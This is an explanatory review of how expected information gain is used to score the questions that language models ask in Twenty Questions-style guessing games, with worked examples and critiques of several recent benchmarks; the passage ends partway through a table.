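# Measuring whether language models choose informative questions under uncertainty

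## What makes a question informative, and how it is scored

Large language models mostly answer questions, but many tasks also require them to ask some. A person who wants a film recommendation rarely starts by describing their taste, and a patient may leave out an important symptom. The model can guess or ask, and one question may clear up far more than another. Researchers mainly use games and puzzles to measure how well models choose questions, because the experimenter knows the hidden answer and can work out how informative each question was.

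Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication to score an experiment by how much it adds to what the experimenter already believed. The same measure applies to questions, because a question is a small experiment that the asker chooses and whose outcome is the reply. Statisticians now call this approach Bayesian experimental design. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successful uses in fields from psychology to physics and neuroscience.

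### Eight animals

Suppose one player, the answerer, secretly picks a dog, cat, horse, mouse, snake, frog, trout or eagle, and another player, the questioner, has to identify it by asking yes/no questions. In most of the experiments, the language model is the questioner. Each animal is a hypothesis, one possible answer to what the questioner wants to know. The animals still possible after the replies so far make up the candidate set. The probabilities the questioner gives them are its belief, which starts at one eighth for each animal.

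Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. Multiply each hypothesis's probability p by log2 p, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With N equally likely hypotheses, the formula reduces to log2 N, so eight animals give 3 bits. If the questioner already suspects the dog and assigns it probability one half, with the other seven animals having equal shares of the rest, the entropy is only 2.4 bits.

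The expected information gain of a question, or EIG, is the average amount by which its answer will lower the entropy, computed before anyone replies. There are two ways to write it, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

EIG = H(hypothesis) − average H(hypothesis | answer)

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer | hypothesis)

The first form is the expected fall in uncertainty about the animal. The second is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the animal. The two are always equal because, on average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the animal by exactly as much as learning the animal would reduce uncertainty about the answer. When there are thousands of hypotheses and only two answers, the second form is far easier to estimate, which matters when the probabilities have to come from a language model.

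"Is it a mammal?" divides the eight animals into two groups of four. Either answer leaves 2 of the initial 3 bits of uncertainty, so the EIG is 1 bit. "Does it have scales?" is true only of the snake and the trout. There is a one-in-four chance of a yes, which leaves 1 bit, and a three-in-four chance of a no, which leaves six animals and 2.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.19 bits, so the EIG is 0.81 bits. The same calculation gives "Is it the snake?" an EIG of 0.54 bits.

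The second form gives these numbers faster. If the answerer is truthful and every animal has a definite answer, the subtracted term is zero, and the EIG is just the entropy of a yes/no reply that comes out "yes" with probability p:

Hb(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

This function peaks at 1 bit when p is one half, so no yes/no question can yield more. A question with four possible answers can yield up to 2 bits. After each reply, the questioner updates the belief and repeats the calculation with the new candidate set. "Does it bark?" is worth 0.54 bits at the start but nothing once the questioner has heard that the animal is not a mammal. The question is then redundant, meaning that its answer already follows from what the questioner knows.

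### Halving, naming, and how children play

Three halving questions always find the animal among eight. Naming the animals one at a time takes between one and seven questions (after seven refusals only one animal is left), with an average of 4.4. The difference grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With a thousand, halving takes ten questions, while naming them one at a time takes about five hundred on average.

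*Experimental Studies of 9-15 Year Old Children's Use of Categorisation* (Bartley, 1982) describes a study of children playing Twenty Questions that Mosher and Hornsby published in 1966. Ninety boys, aged about six, eight and eleven, looked at 42 pictures of familiar objects and tried to find the one the experimenter had in mind. Mosher and Hornsby called questions that cover several pictures "constraint seeking" and the naming of single pictures "hypothesis scanning". Only five of the 30 six-year-olds asked any constraint question, while every eleven-year-old did. The six-year-olds needed 26 questions on average, the eight-year-olds 15 and the eleven-year-olds 11. Naming the pictures in random order without repeats would take between 21 and 22 questions on average, and halving the remaining pictures with each question would leave one picture after five or six.

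Many later studies, including some of language models, borrowed the two categories, which are a rough and sometimes misleading stand-in for EIG. Mosher and Hornsby themselves noticed "pseudoconstraints", questions that have a general form but test only one item. If an array has a single dog, "does it bark?" splits the pictures exactly as "is it the dog?" would. Bartley later ran Twenty Questions with 108 children aged nine to fifteen and found that the older ones asked more category questions but did not solve the problem in significantly fewer questions. Bartley concluded that the halving strategy does not develop by itself.

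Naming a single possibility can also be the best choice. Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015), in *Children adapt their questions to achieve efficient search*, point out that naming is the most uneven way to split the possibilities, and that how informative it is depends on their probabilities. They gave children and young adults ten possible reasons why a man was late for work. If all ten are equally likely, asking about one of them yields 0.47 bits, and even a poor category question that separates two reasons from eight yields 0.72. But if one reason accounts for a quarter of all late arrivals, asking about it yields 0.81. Participants adjusted in the right direction, and even the seven- and eight-year-olds asked more category questions when the reasons were equally likely.

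### Expected gain and realised gain

The boys in Mosher and Hornsby's study also played a second game, with a limit of ten questions. The gap between the age groups was much smaller in this game, which 11 of the 30 six-year-olds won, against 12 of the eight-year-olds and 16 of the eleven-year-olds. The experimenters suspected that the youngest did well partly because the hidden object was a doll, which is a popular guess.

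Realised information gain is the fall in entropy after the actual answer, so it is high for a lucky guess. "Is it the snake?" gains the full 3 bits if the answer is yes and only 0.19 if it is no. Weighted by their probabilities (one in eight and seven in eight), these gains average to the EIG of 0.54 bits. Realised gain can be negative, although EIG cannot. A questioner who is 90% sure of the dog and spreads the rest evenly over the other animals has only 0.75 bits of uncertainty. If they ask "Is it the dog?" and the answer is no, their uncertainty rises to 2.81 bits. The question was still sensible, with an EIG of 0.47 bits.

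Win rates and the number of questions per game mix skill with luck, and a few dozen games may not be enough to separate them. Expected information gain (EIG) removes the luck of the answer, but calculating it requires specifying what the questioner believed when it asked. Experimenters usually treat all remaining candidates as equally likely and assume that the questioner has correctly ruled out the rest. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) scores questions this way and lists both assumptions among its limitations, since a language model may favour some candidates from the start and may lose track of what it has excluded.

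In their experiments, Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model from 2023, played Twenty Questions with sets of eight candidates. Across three test sets, its questions averaged 0.29 to 0.35 bits in the games it won. This is very low, because any question that divides a set of eight or fewer equally likely candidates is worth at least 0.54 bits. More than a third of the model's questions must therefore have failed to divide the set, and at most one of these per game was useful, the one that named the last remaining candidate. After the researchers trained the model on pairs of better and worse questions, the averages rose to between 0.40 and 0.47 bits. The model is several generations old, so its scores are no guide to how current systems perform.

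### Answers that may be wrong

Real answerers misread, misunderstand and mistype. Suppose the answerer gives the wrong reply with probability e, whatever the question and whatever the truth. The questioner hears "yes" if the true answer is yes and comes through intact, or if it is no and gets flipped, which together have probability p(1−e) + (1−p)e, or e + (1−2e)p. Someone who already knew the animal would still be unsure of the reply, by Hb(e). Putting both into the second form gives

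EIG = Hb(e + (1−2e)p) − Hb(e)

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for a version of Battleship in which the answerer may make mistakes. The first term is the uncertainty about the reply the questioner will hear, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the answerer's mistakes and carries no information about the animal.

If the answerer is wrong 10% of the time, Hb(e) is 0.469 bits, so the best possible yes/no question yields 0.531 bits instead of 1, a loss of nearly half. Questions where yes and no aren't equally likely lose a slightly larger share of their information.

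| Animals for "yes" / "no" | Gain if the true answer is yes | Gain if it is no | EIG, truthful answerer | EIG, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 / 5 | 1.42 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 / 6 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 1 / 7 | 3.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 0 / 8 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Bits of information from one yes/no question about eight equally likely animals. The two columns of realised gain assume a truthful answerer.*

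Errors also change how the questioner should update. A "yes" to "is it a mammal?" now raises the probability of each mammal from 12.5% to 22.5% and lowers that of each other animal, such as the snake, to 2.5% instead of eliminating it. After three halving questions, the most likely animal has a probability of 73%, whereas truthful answers would have identified it with certainty. Errors can also make it useful to repeat a question. If they are independent, repeating "is it a mammal?" after a first "yes" provides another 0.21 bits. The repeat provides no information if the answerer would make the same mistake again, as someone who believes that a trout is a mammal would.

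### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

Choosing the question whose answer is hardest to predict is a reliable rule only when each hypothesis fixes the answer, as it does with the animals. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which a system meant to learn someone's taste in films asks which ice cream they like best. The answer is very hard to predict, and its entropy would be 2 bits if there were four equally popular flavours. But a person's taste in films has no bearing on their taste in ice cream, so someone who knew the film taste perfectly would be just as unsure of the flavour. The second form of the EIG is therefore 2 bits minus 2 bits, which is zero.

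Choudhury and colleagues give a milder example, a game in which the hidden item is a famous man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if one knew who the person was, so its expected information gain is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a similar answer entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if one knew who the person was, so its expected information gain is only 0.01 bits.

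They note that most earlier attempts to pick a language model's questions by calculation assumed the hypothesis fully determines the answer, which reduces the EIG to the entropy of the answer. This does little harm for questions about animals, but with tastes, vague questions or unreliable answerers it can favor questions whose answers are unpredictable but reveal little about the hypothesis. An older simulation suggests how serious this problem can be. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, tried to identify which of four economic theories governed a simulated person's partly random choices between pairs of lotteries. Picking the pair with the least predictable choice did significantly worse than picking pairs at random, while picking by information gain did better than random.

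### One question at a time, or a plan

All of these scores evaluate only the next question. Always asking the question with the highest EIG is a greedy strategy, which can pass over a weaker first question that would have made a much stronger second one possible. Rainforth and colleagues consider this a real, if subtle, defect of the usual step-by-step method.

When questions can divide the candidate set in any way, as in the animal example ("is it the dog, the cat, the frog or the trout?"), halving the set at every turn is also the best complete plan. When only certain questions are available, halving may not be best, because the most even split now may leave a set that no later question divides well. A complete plan is then a tree, with a question at each fork and a hypothesis at the end of each branch, and the best tree needs the fewest questions on average to reach a hypothesis. Finding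 that tree is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect an efficient method that always succeeds.

In *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) bounded how far greedy play can fall behind the best decision tree when n hypotheses are equally likely and answers are truthful. If the best tree needs C questions on average, greedy play needs at most a constant multiple of C log n / log C, and they construct problems where it does fall that far behind. With their constants, if the best tree separates a million hypotheses in 20 questions on average, greedy play needs at most about 550, compared with half a million for naming the hypotheses one by one. For eight animals, the same bound allows 34 questions, which is more than it would take to ask about each animal in turn. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust greedy play in large problems,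 while in small ones its performance is easy to check directly.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain why greedy play holds up as well as it does. The benefit of a given question shows diminishing returns: the share of the original probability that it can be expected to rule out only shrinks as other answers come in. A good question that the questioner postpones does not turn into a far better one later. (This holds for probability ruled out and not for bits. Naming the dog is worth 0.54 bits with eight animals left and a full bit with two.)

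The guarantee fails when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose two hidden switches are each equally likely to be up or down, and the questioner wants to know only whether their positions match. Either switch's position alone provides zero bits about this, but the two together settle it. A greedy questioner therefore rates both questions as worthless. Golovin and colleagues constructed such problems in which greedy information gain needs on the order of n / log n times as many questions as the optimum, which for large n is hardly better than having no method. Random errors by the answerer do not cause this by themselves. According to *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016), greedy choice stays close to optimal if the answers are independent of one another once the target is fixed, but can otherwise do arbitrarily badly. The switches violate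 this condition because, once the questioner knows whether they match, the position of one reveals the position of the other.

Planning ahead also helps when an early choice limits later ones. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, simulated a vehicle that takes two readings to locate the source of a contaminant while the wind carries the plume to the right. The greedy vehicle drives left for the best immediate reading and then has to chase the plume. The planning vehicle generally heads right from the start. After a deduction for distance travelled, the planning vehicle scored 0.15 ± 0.02 and the greedy one 0.07 ± 0.02. Much of that gap comes from the deduction for distance, whereas in a guessing game one question doesn't limit what can be asked next. Longer plans also take far more computation. Grand and colleagues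 point out that planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, and they look only one step ahead. The best single question is therefore a fair standard for a model in a guessing game with a free choice of questions.

### Information and what it is good for

Lindley wrote that the measure suited experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". But questioners often do have a decision to make, and the most informative question may not be the one that best helps them make it.

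Suppose the hidden animal is in a box, and the questioner must decide whether to put on gloves before reaching in. Only the snake calls for gloves, and either wrong choice has a loss of 1. Without asking anything, the best decision is bare hands, with an expected loss of one eighth. "Is it a mammal?" yields one bit of information about the animal but doesn't improve the decision. After a "yes", bare hands are safe. After a "no", the probability of the snake is one quarter, so bare hands are still the better choice. The expected loss over both replies therefore remains one eighth. "Is it the snake?" yields only 0.54 bits but reduces the expected loss to zero.

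Decision theorists call this second quantity the value of information, which is the expected reduction in the loss of the best decision. Golovin and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. EIG can be brought closer to it by changing the hypotheses to match what the questioner is supposed to find out, and much of the skill in scoring questions lies in choosing them. If the two hypotheses are "snake" and "not snake", the mammal question falls from 1 bit to 0.14, while the snake question still scores 0.54, which is now all of the uncertainty.

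Scoring each question by its immediate value can fail when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the questioner may not name the snake and can only ask whether the animal has scales and whether it lives in water (as the trout and the frog do). A "yes" to scales leaves the snake and the trout equally likely, and asking the question keeps the expected loss at one eighth. The question about water does not lower it either. The two answers together identify the snake and remove the loss completely, but a questioner who considers only the value of the next question rates both at zero and reaches into the box. Information gain does better here because the scales question provides 0.29 bits about whether the animal is the snake. In the lottery simulation by Golovin and colleagues, choosing each test by its immediate value for the decision also did worse than choosing at random.

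## Guessing a city or an object: scoring each question in a game

In a guessing game, the questioner only has to identify the hidden item, so the most informative question is usually also the most useful one. Experimenters score a question by comparing how many candidates were possible before it with how many remain after the answer. This is easy with a fixed list of candidates. If the hidden item could be any object, the experimenter needs a substitute for the list, and the scores depend heavily on that substitute.

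### Early scoring with ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy*, Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023) used Twenty Questions to study how a large language model seeks information, and knew of no earlier work that had done so. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. It received a list of 8 or 16 items that good questions could repeatedly halve, such as four fruits, two of them sweet, and four weapons. One copy of the model asked the questions and another answered them.

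To score each question, a third copy of the model answered it once for every item on the list. The split between yes and no answers gave the question's expected information gain, which did not depend on the hidden item. The method's accuracy depends on the third copy's knowledge, and in a check of 180 questions the copy was right 83% of the time.

With eight items, an ideal player needs 3.5 turns on average, because two halving questions leave two items and naming one of them ends the game half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 7.24 turns. Naming the items one by one takes only 4.5 turns on average if the last item also has to be named (Bertolazzi and colleagues use a rougher figure of 4). The model's opening questions were almost as informative as the ideal player's, but 39% of its second questions provided no information, and 29% of all its questions came after the answers had already singled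 out one item. It still looked like a competent adult by Mosher and Hornsby's categories, because 74% of its questions asked about a property rather than a single item.

The researchers then told the model to list the remaining candidates before each question. The average number of turns fell to 6.4, and the share of questions about items it had already excluded fell from 13.5% to 8.4%. Bertolazzi and colleagues concluded that the model's main weakness was keeping track of the candidate set. That can only be part of the explanation, because questions that did not divide the remaining candidates made up 25% of the total before the change and 27% after.

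Their averages also include only games that the answerer declared won. According to the supplement by Bertolazzi and colleagues, the answerer wrongly declared a win in 12% of the eight-item games. In one, the hidden item was a pair of socks, but the answerer congratulated the questioner on guessing "scarf".

### Guess My City

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) uses a longer list and newer models. In its game, Guess My City, the hidden city is one of the world's 40 most populous, so the questioner starts with log2 40 = 5.32 bits of uncertainty. One model, the questioner, asks a yes/no question. A second, the answerer, is given the city and replies. A third, the "pruner", removes the cities that the reply excludes. The score for each turn is the realised gain, calculated from the number of cities on the list before and after.

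Each questioner played 120 games per condition, three for each city, with a limit of 30 turns per game. Using every city equally often removes much of the luck. If the answerer and the pruner make no mistakes, the realised gain of an opening question, averaged over all 40 targets, equals its expected gain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, played both roles. The pruner was also told to leave the list unchanged when in doubt, so a good question that it failed to interpret would score zero.

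Identifying one of 40 cities takes at least 5.4 yes/no questions on average, because the best possible tree of questions identifies 24 of them in five questions and the other 16 in six. But the game ends only when the questioner names the city, and that turn counts. The best plan is to halve the list three times, which leaves five cities, then split those into groups of two and three and name the remaining cities one at a time. Naming takes 1.5 turns on average with two cities left and 2 turns with three, so the whole game takes 5.8 turns on average. A player who splits the list perfectly but names a city only when certain needs 6.4.

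In one condition, the questioner saw the current list at every turn, with ruled-out candidates removed and the rest arranged by region, country and state. In the other, it saw only the conversation.

| Questioner | Reasoning | List visible: wins, turns | List hidden: wins, turns | List hidden: bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 100%, 9.3 | 81%, 18.7 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on word games | no | 100%, 9.6 | 78%, 17.2 | 5.14 |
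| Qwen3-8B | no | 77%, 16.0 | 8%, 29.6 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 100%, 8.9 | 94%, 15.8 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | no | 100%, 8.0 | 10%, 29.1 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | yes | 100%, 7.1 | 93%, 14.9 | 5.11 |

*Results from Pedrozo and colleagues. Turns are averages over all games, including lost ones. The most that a questioner can remove is 5.32 bits.*

With the list visible, most of these models play well. The best average, 7.12 turns, is 1.3 turns above the minimum, and about half of that gap would disappear if the model named a city before it was sure. Reasoning saves the 30-billion-parameter model less than one turn. The exception is Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which won 77% of its games in 16.0 turns on average. Reading city names off the list would win 75% within the limit, in 19.1 turns.

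### When the list is hidden

Hiding the list sharply lowered the two Qwen models' win rates unless they reasoned first. Qwen3-8B won 8% of games with reasoning switched off and 94% with it on. The 30-billion-parameter version won 10% without reasoning and 93% with it, but this comparison is less clean because it uses two separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The older Llama-3.1-8B won 81% without any reasoning, so the game doesn't require reasoning.

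The last column of the table suggests that bad questions did not cause the collapse. Qwen3-8B without reasoning removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, leaving 0.37 on average. A game that ends with two or more cities on the list has at least one bit left, so at most 37% of its games can have ended that way. In the other 63% or more, the pruner's list was down to a single city, but the model won only 8% of its games. So in most games, the model's questions had narrowed the list to one city, but it never named that city.

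One possible reason is that the questioner was not told the game used only 40 cities. If the list has only one city in a particular country, learning the country leaves the pruner with one candidate, but a questioner that cannot see the list must still consider every other city in that country. Another possible reason is that the questioner was told to avoid questions that reveal the target, although it could win only by naming the target. Llama usually won under the same instructions, so they do not stop every model. Pedrozo and colleagues did not run a version of the game that would separate these explanations from a failure of questioning.

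Scoring questions against a list that the player cannot see also distorts the measured gains. Once only one listed city remains, a question that rules out a dozen unlisted cities in the same country scores zero. A player considering a thousand cities would also need about ten questions, even if each one halved the possibilities. Qwen3-30B Thinking's rise from 7.1 to 14.9 turns therefore does not show that its questions became half as good.

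The visible condition helps the questioner in two ways, by showing which cities are possible and by keeping that list up to date. Bertolazzi and colleagues had shown GPT-3.5-turbo the list of candidates once and left the model to update it. Giving the model the list only once in Guess My City would show how much of the benefit comes from each kind of help.

When the questioner wins, the average gain per turn provides almost no information beyond the number of turns. Naming the city always reduces the list to one, so every won game removes 5.32 bits of uncertainty, and the average gain is 5.32 divided by the number of turns. The turn-by-turn scores are more useful for seeing where in a game the questions weaken and for assessing lost games, such as Qwen3-8B's.

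### Best questions in hindsight

A reasoning model's written trace often mentions several candidate questions before the one it asks. Pedrozo and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract these candidates, and calculated the gain each would have produced if asked. They then checked how often the questioner had chosen the one with the highest gain.

| Questioner and list | Questions considered per turn | Chose the "best" | Random choice | Gain of chosen question | Gain of "best" question |
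|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, visible | 5.9 | 26% | about 17% | 0.77 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, visible | 5.1 | 36% | about 20% | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-30B, hidden | 7.6 | 25% | about 13% | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B, hidden | 9.7 | 19% | about 10% | 0.41 | 0.94 |

*Gains in bits. The column for random choice is one divided by the average number of questions considered, and the others are from Pedrozo and colleagues.*

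On 64% to 81% of turns, the models do not ask the highest-scoring question they have thought of, but that question is mostly the one that would have been lucky. Each score uses the answer for the actual hidden city, which the questioner could not have known. This is how the highest-scoring questions can average 1.40 and 1.11 bits when the list is visible, even though no yes/no question can have an expected gain above 1 bit.

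Naming a single city is an extreme case. With 40 cities left, "Is it Tokyo?" has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, but if the city is Tokyo, the question scores 5.32 bits, more than any sensible alternative. A questioner that listed all 40 names in its reasoning and then asked something else would always have rejected a question that scores 5.32 bits.

Less extreme questions cause the same problem. Suppose the questioner has six questions to choose from. One splits the cities 20 to 20 and gains exactly 1 bit. Each of the other five asks about a property that a quarter of the cities have, so its expected gain is 0.81 bits, but it scores 2 bits if the answer is yes. A perfect questioner always picks the even split. If the five properties are independent, the hidden city has at least one of them 76% of the time, and each time the scoring counts the even split as a mistake. A perfect questioner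 would therefore score 24%, which is about what Qwen3-30B scored with about six questions to choose from.

So we cannot conclude from the figures of 19% to 36% that the models choose badly. They are one and a half to two times what random choice would give, which is weak evidence that the models choose with some skill. With the list visible, Qwen3-30B's chosen questions averaged 0.77 bits. Better choices could have added at most 0.23 bits, which is less than the 0.63-bit gap between the two columns.

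The comparison between the models has the same weakness. The larger model has higher "best" scores when the list is visible, and Pedrozo and colleagues infer that it thinks of more promising questions. But it may just think of more specific ones, which score higher when they happen to be right. Calculating expected gains would settle this, and the game already has everything needed to do it. The answerer would reply to each considered question once for every remaining city, as in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment.

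### GuessingGame: no list at all

Many real questions don't come with a list of possible answers. *GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) gave the questioner no list of candidates and let it ask anything except what the hidden object was, including open questions such as "What material is it made of?" Each condition had one game of up to 50 turns for each of 858 everyday objects. In the main experiments, LLaMA-3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, both asked and answered the questions, and another copy checked that the questions followed the rules.

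Candidates cannot be counted without a list, so Hutson and colleagues devised two substitutes for the count. Both score an exchange after the question is answered.

The first tracks a belief over concepts, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", instead of objects:

1. Another model reads the latest question and answer and lists up to five concepts, each with a score r between −1 and 1 for how strongly the answer supports it. A score of −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic".
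2. A concept already in the belief has its probability multiplied by e^r. A new concept enters with weight e^r.
3. The weights are rescaled to add up to one, and concepts with too small a share drop out.
4. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one, Σ new × log(new / old), which measures how far the belief has moved.

For an ordinary belief over candidates, this divergence is a sound alternative to the fall in entropy because it is never negative and its average over the possible answers is the EIG. A belief over concepts is different because several concepts can be true of the same object. An object can be both metal and a kitchen appliance, so a belief concentrated on "metal" may still leave many possible objects.

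New concepts also dominate the calculation. Suppose the belief is split equally between "man-made" and "used indoors", and the answer introduces "metal" with a score of 0.9. By the printed equations, "metal" gets a weight of 2.46, against a total of 1 for everything learned before, and so takes 71% of the belief. Its old probability was zero, which the formula replaces with 10⁻¹² to avoid dividing by zero. The resulting gain, before any concepts drop out, is about 27 bits, enough to pick one object out of more than a hundred million. If the answer had given the same score to "man-made", which was already present, the gain would have been 0.13 bits. The measure therefore largely tracks how many new concepts an answer introduces, which is related to informativeness but is different from uncertainty about the object.

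The second measure uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a knife is used for cutting". Starting with every object in the database, a program finds the concepts whose wording is closest in meaning to the answer and keeps only the objects that ConceptNet links to at least one of them. The gain is log2(objects before / objects after). This is the same calculation as in Guess My City, but with a much less reliable pruner. If nobody has recorded that a ladle can be metal, the answer "metal" eliminates ladles. The matching step as described uses only the text of the answer, so a bare "no" provides almost no information for matching.

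### Does higher gain make games shorter?

Hutson and colleagues tested their measures by checking whether games with a higher average gain per question were shorter. In a statistical model of the time to success, an increase of one standard deviation in the concept measure multiplied the expected number of turns by e^−0.57, a reduction of 43%. For the ConceptNet measure, the reduction was 19%. Two of the researchers and two volunteers also played 40 games each. The relationship was closer in their games, with rank correlations of −0.95 and −0.90 between average gain and length, compared with −0.63 for LLaMA.

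Part of this relationship comes from dividing by the number of questions. A useless measure that gave ten points to the first question of every game and none to the others would have an average score of ten divided by the number of questions, so its rank correlation with game length would be a perfect −1. Both measures in GuessingGame tend toward this pattern, because the first exchange fills an empty belief with new concepts and the ConceptNet pool can only shrink so far. A better test would measure whether the gain from, say, the first five questions predicts how many more the player needs.

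The researchers also chose the settings of the concept measure that gave the strongest correlation with game length in a sample of 40 games. Across the settings they tried, the correlation ranged from −0.78 to +0.74, so under some settings higher gain was strongly associated with longer games. For ConceptNet, they tried seven thresholds for how closely a concept must match and adopted the only one with a statistically significant effect on game length in their main model. The 43% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a better question shortens a game.

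### Repeated questions and open questions

The more useful result is in the success rates, which do not depend on either measure. Playing freely, LLaMA found 39.4% of the objects, and 94% of its questions were yes/no. It often asked a run of near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Hutson and colleagues call this enumeration, and it made up 14% of all LLaMA's questions.

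The researchers sorted questions into five types: physical attributes, function, location, category and direct guesses. Attribute questions had the highest average gain on both measures. Location questions had the lowest by the concept measure but were slightly above average by ConceptNet. When LLaMA could ask only one type of question besides direct guesses, it found 35.8% of the objects using attribute questions, 31.0% using function questions and 18.4% using location questions. An object has many attributes to ask about but is usually found in only one or two places.

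Gain fell sharply when LLaMA asked the same type of question several times in a row, so the researchers forbade two consecutive questions of the same type. With this rule, the success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%, the average length of successful games fell from 23.3 questions to 12.6, and enumeration almost disappeared.

However, the ban also raised the share of open questions from 6% to 42%. When the researchers instead required open questions, except for direct guesses, success reached 97.4% in 8.3 questions, and adding the ban raised it only to 98.1%. Much of the benefit of variety may therefore have come from open questions. The same requirement raised GPT-4o's success from 64.1% to 98.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's success rose from 74.1% to 87.3%, but it mostly failed to follow the instruction, and only 24% of its questions were open. Adding the ban raised that share to 60% and its success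 to 97.7%.

An open question such as "What is it used for?" can yield more than one bit and nearly give an object away, so the result depends partly on the answerer. The experiment shows that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, could play in a far better way but seldom did so unprompted. With the right instruction, LLaMA performed about as well as people: the two researchers who played won 96% of their games in 7.0 questions on average, and the volunteers won 89% in 9.2.

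GuessingGame can compare whole strategies on a task closer to ordinary conversation than guessing from a list of 40 cities. It cannot show that a particular question was redundant or that a better one was available, because it does not define which answers were still possible when the model asked.

### An "optimal" player that knows the answer

*AFFORDANCE20Q*, by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), returns to a short list but still measures how far a belief moves. The questioner sees eight possible uses for an object, such as piercing or conducting heat, and has to find the one that applies to a hidden object by asking about the object's physical properties. The researchers chose ten typical objects for each use. Each use's share of the belief depends on how many of its typical objects fit all the answers so far.

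Five people solved 64.2% of their games. Among 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 45.9%, and GPT-5 solved 35.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, solved 40.5%. The models' gain per question fell towards zero after about the fifth turn, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to find questions that separate the last few possibilities. Questioning is only part of the difficulty, because when the researchers told models the name of the object in 295 of the games, the models still chose the right use only 55% to 76% of the time.

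To show what good questioning would look like, the researchers built an "optimal" player that solves every game, taking 2.5 turns on average. At each turn it asks the question that most raises the probability of the correct use, so it must know the correct use in advance. A player that starts without the answer cannot match it, because identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes 3 bits, or at least three yes/no questions on average. Comparing the models' gain with this player's is therefore another comparison with hindsight.

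Jiang and colleagues also built a player that does not know the answer and always asks the question expected to reduce entropy most. It solved 51.2% of the games, more than any model but fewer than the people, and took 4.6 turns compared with their 10.7. Its questions were the best available given its own beliefs, so its failures probably come from those beliefs, which rest on ten typical objects per use. A hidden object such as a spatula with an unusual hollow handle may fit none of them. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find a related gap in the Twenty Questions part of a larger test, where models whose questions have similar expected gain differ considerably in how often they name the right item.

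## Twenty Questions with the information gain calculated outside the model

To win a guessing game, a model has to track what is still possible, think of questions, pick a good one and name the answer. A score for the whole game does not show which of these steps the model does badly. BED-LLM, a method Choudhury and colleagues published in 2025, splits the steps between the model and an ordinary program. The researchers then gave single steps back to the model and measured how much worse it played.

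### How BED-LLM chooses a question

The questioner knows only that it is looking for an animal, a celebrity or a thing. It has no list of candidates. Before each question, the program goes through five steps:

1. It asks the model for a varied list of hypotheses that fit the answers so far, and adds those left over from the previous turn. It aims for at least 15.
2. It removes hypotheses that contradict an earlier answer. For one hypothesis at a time, it asks the model how likely each reply received so far would be. If any reply gets a probability below 0.2, the hypothesis goes. The others all get equal weight.
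3. It shows the model the surviving hypotheses and asks for 15 questions that would divide them roughly evenly.
4. It asks the model how likely each answer to each question would be under each hypothesis, and calculates the questions' expected information gain (EIG).
5. It asks the question with the highest EIG and records the reply. If only one hypothesis is left, it asks whether that is the answer.

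The model supplies ideas and answers small questions, such as whether a penguin is a mammal. It never has to estimate how probable a hypothesis is or compare two questions.

For a yes/no question, let p₁ to p_N be the model's probabilities of a "yes" under each of the N hypotheses. The program uses the second form of the EIG, the uncertainty about the answer minus what would remain if the hypothesis were known:

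EIG ≈ Hb((p₁ + … + p_N) / N) − (Hb(p₁) + … + Hb(p_N)) / N

Suppose four animals are left, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities of a "yes":

| Question | Otter | Beaver | Penguin | Crocodile | Entropy of answer | Left if animal known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Does it build dams? | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
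| Is it cute? | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

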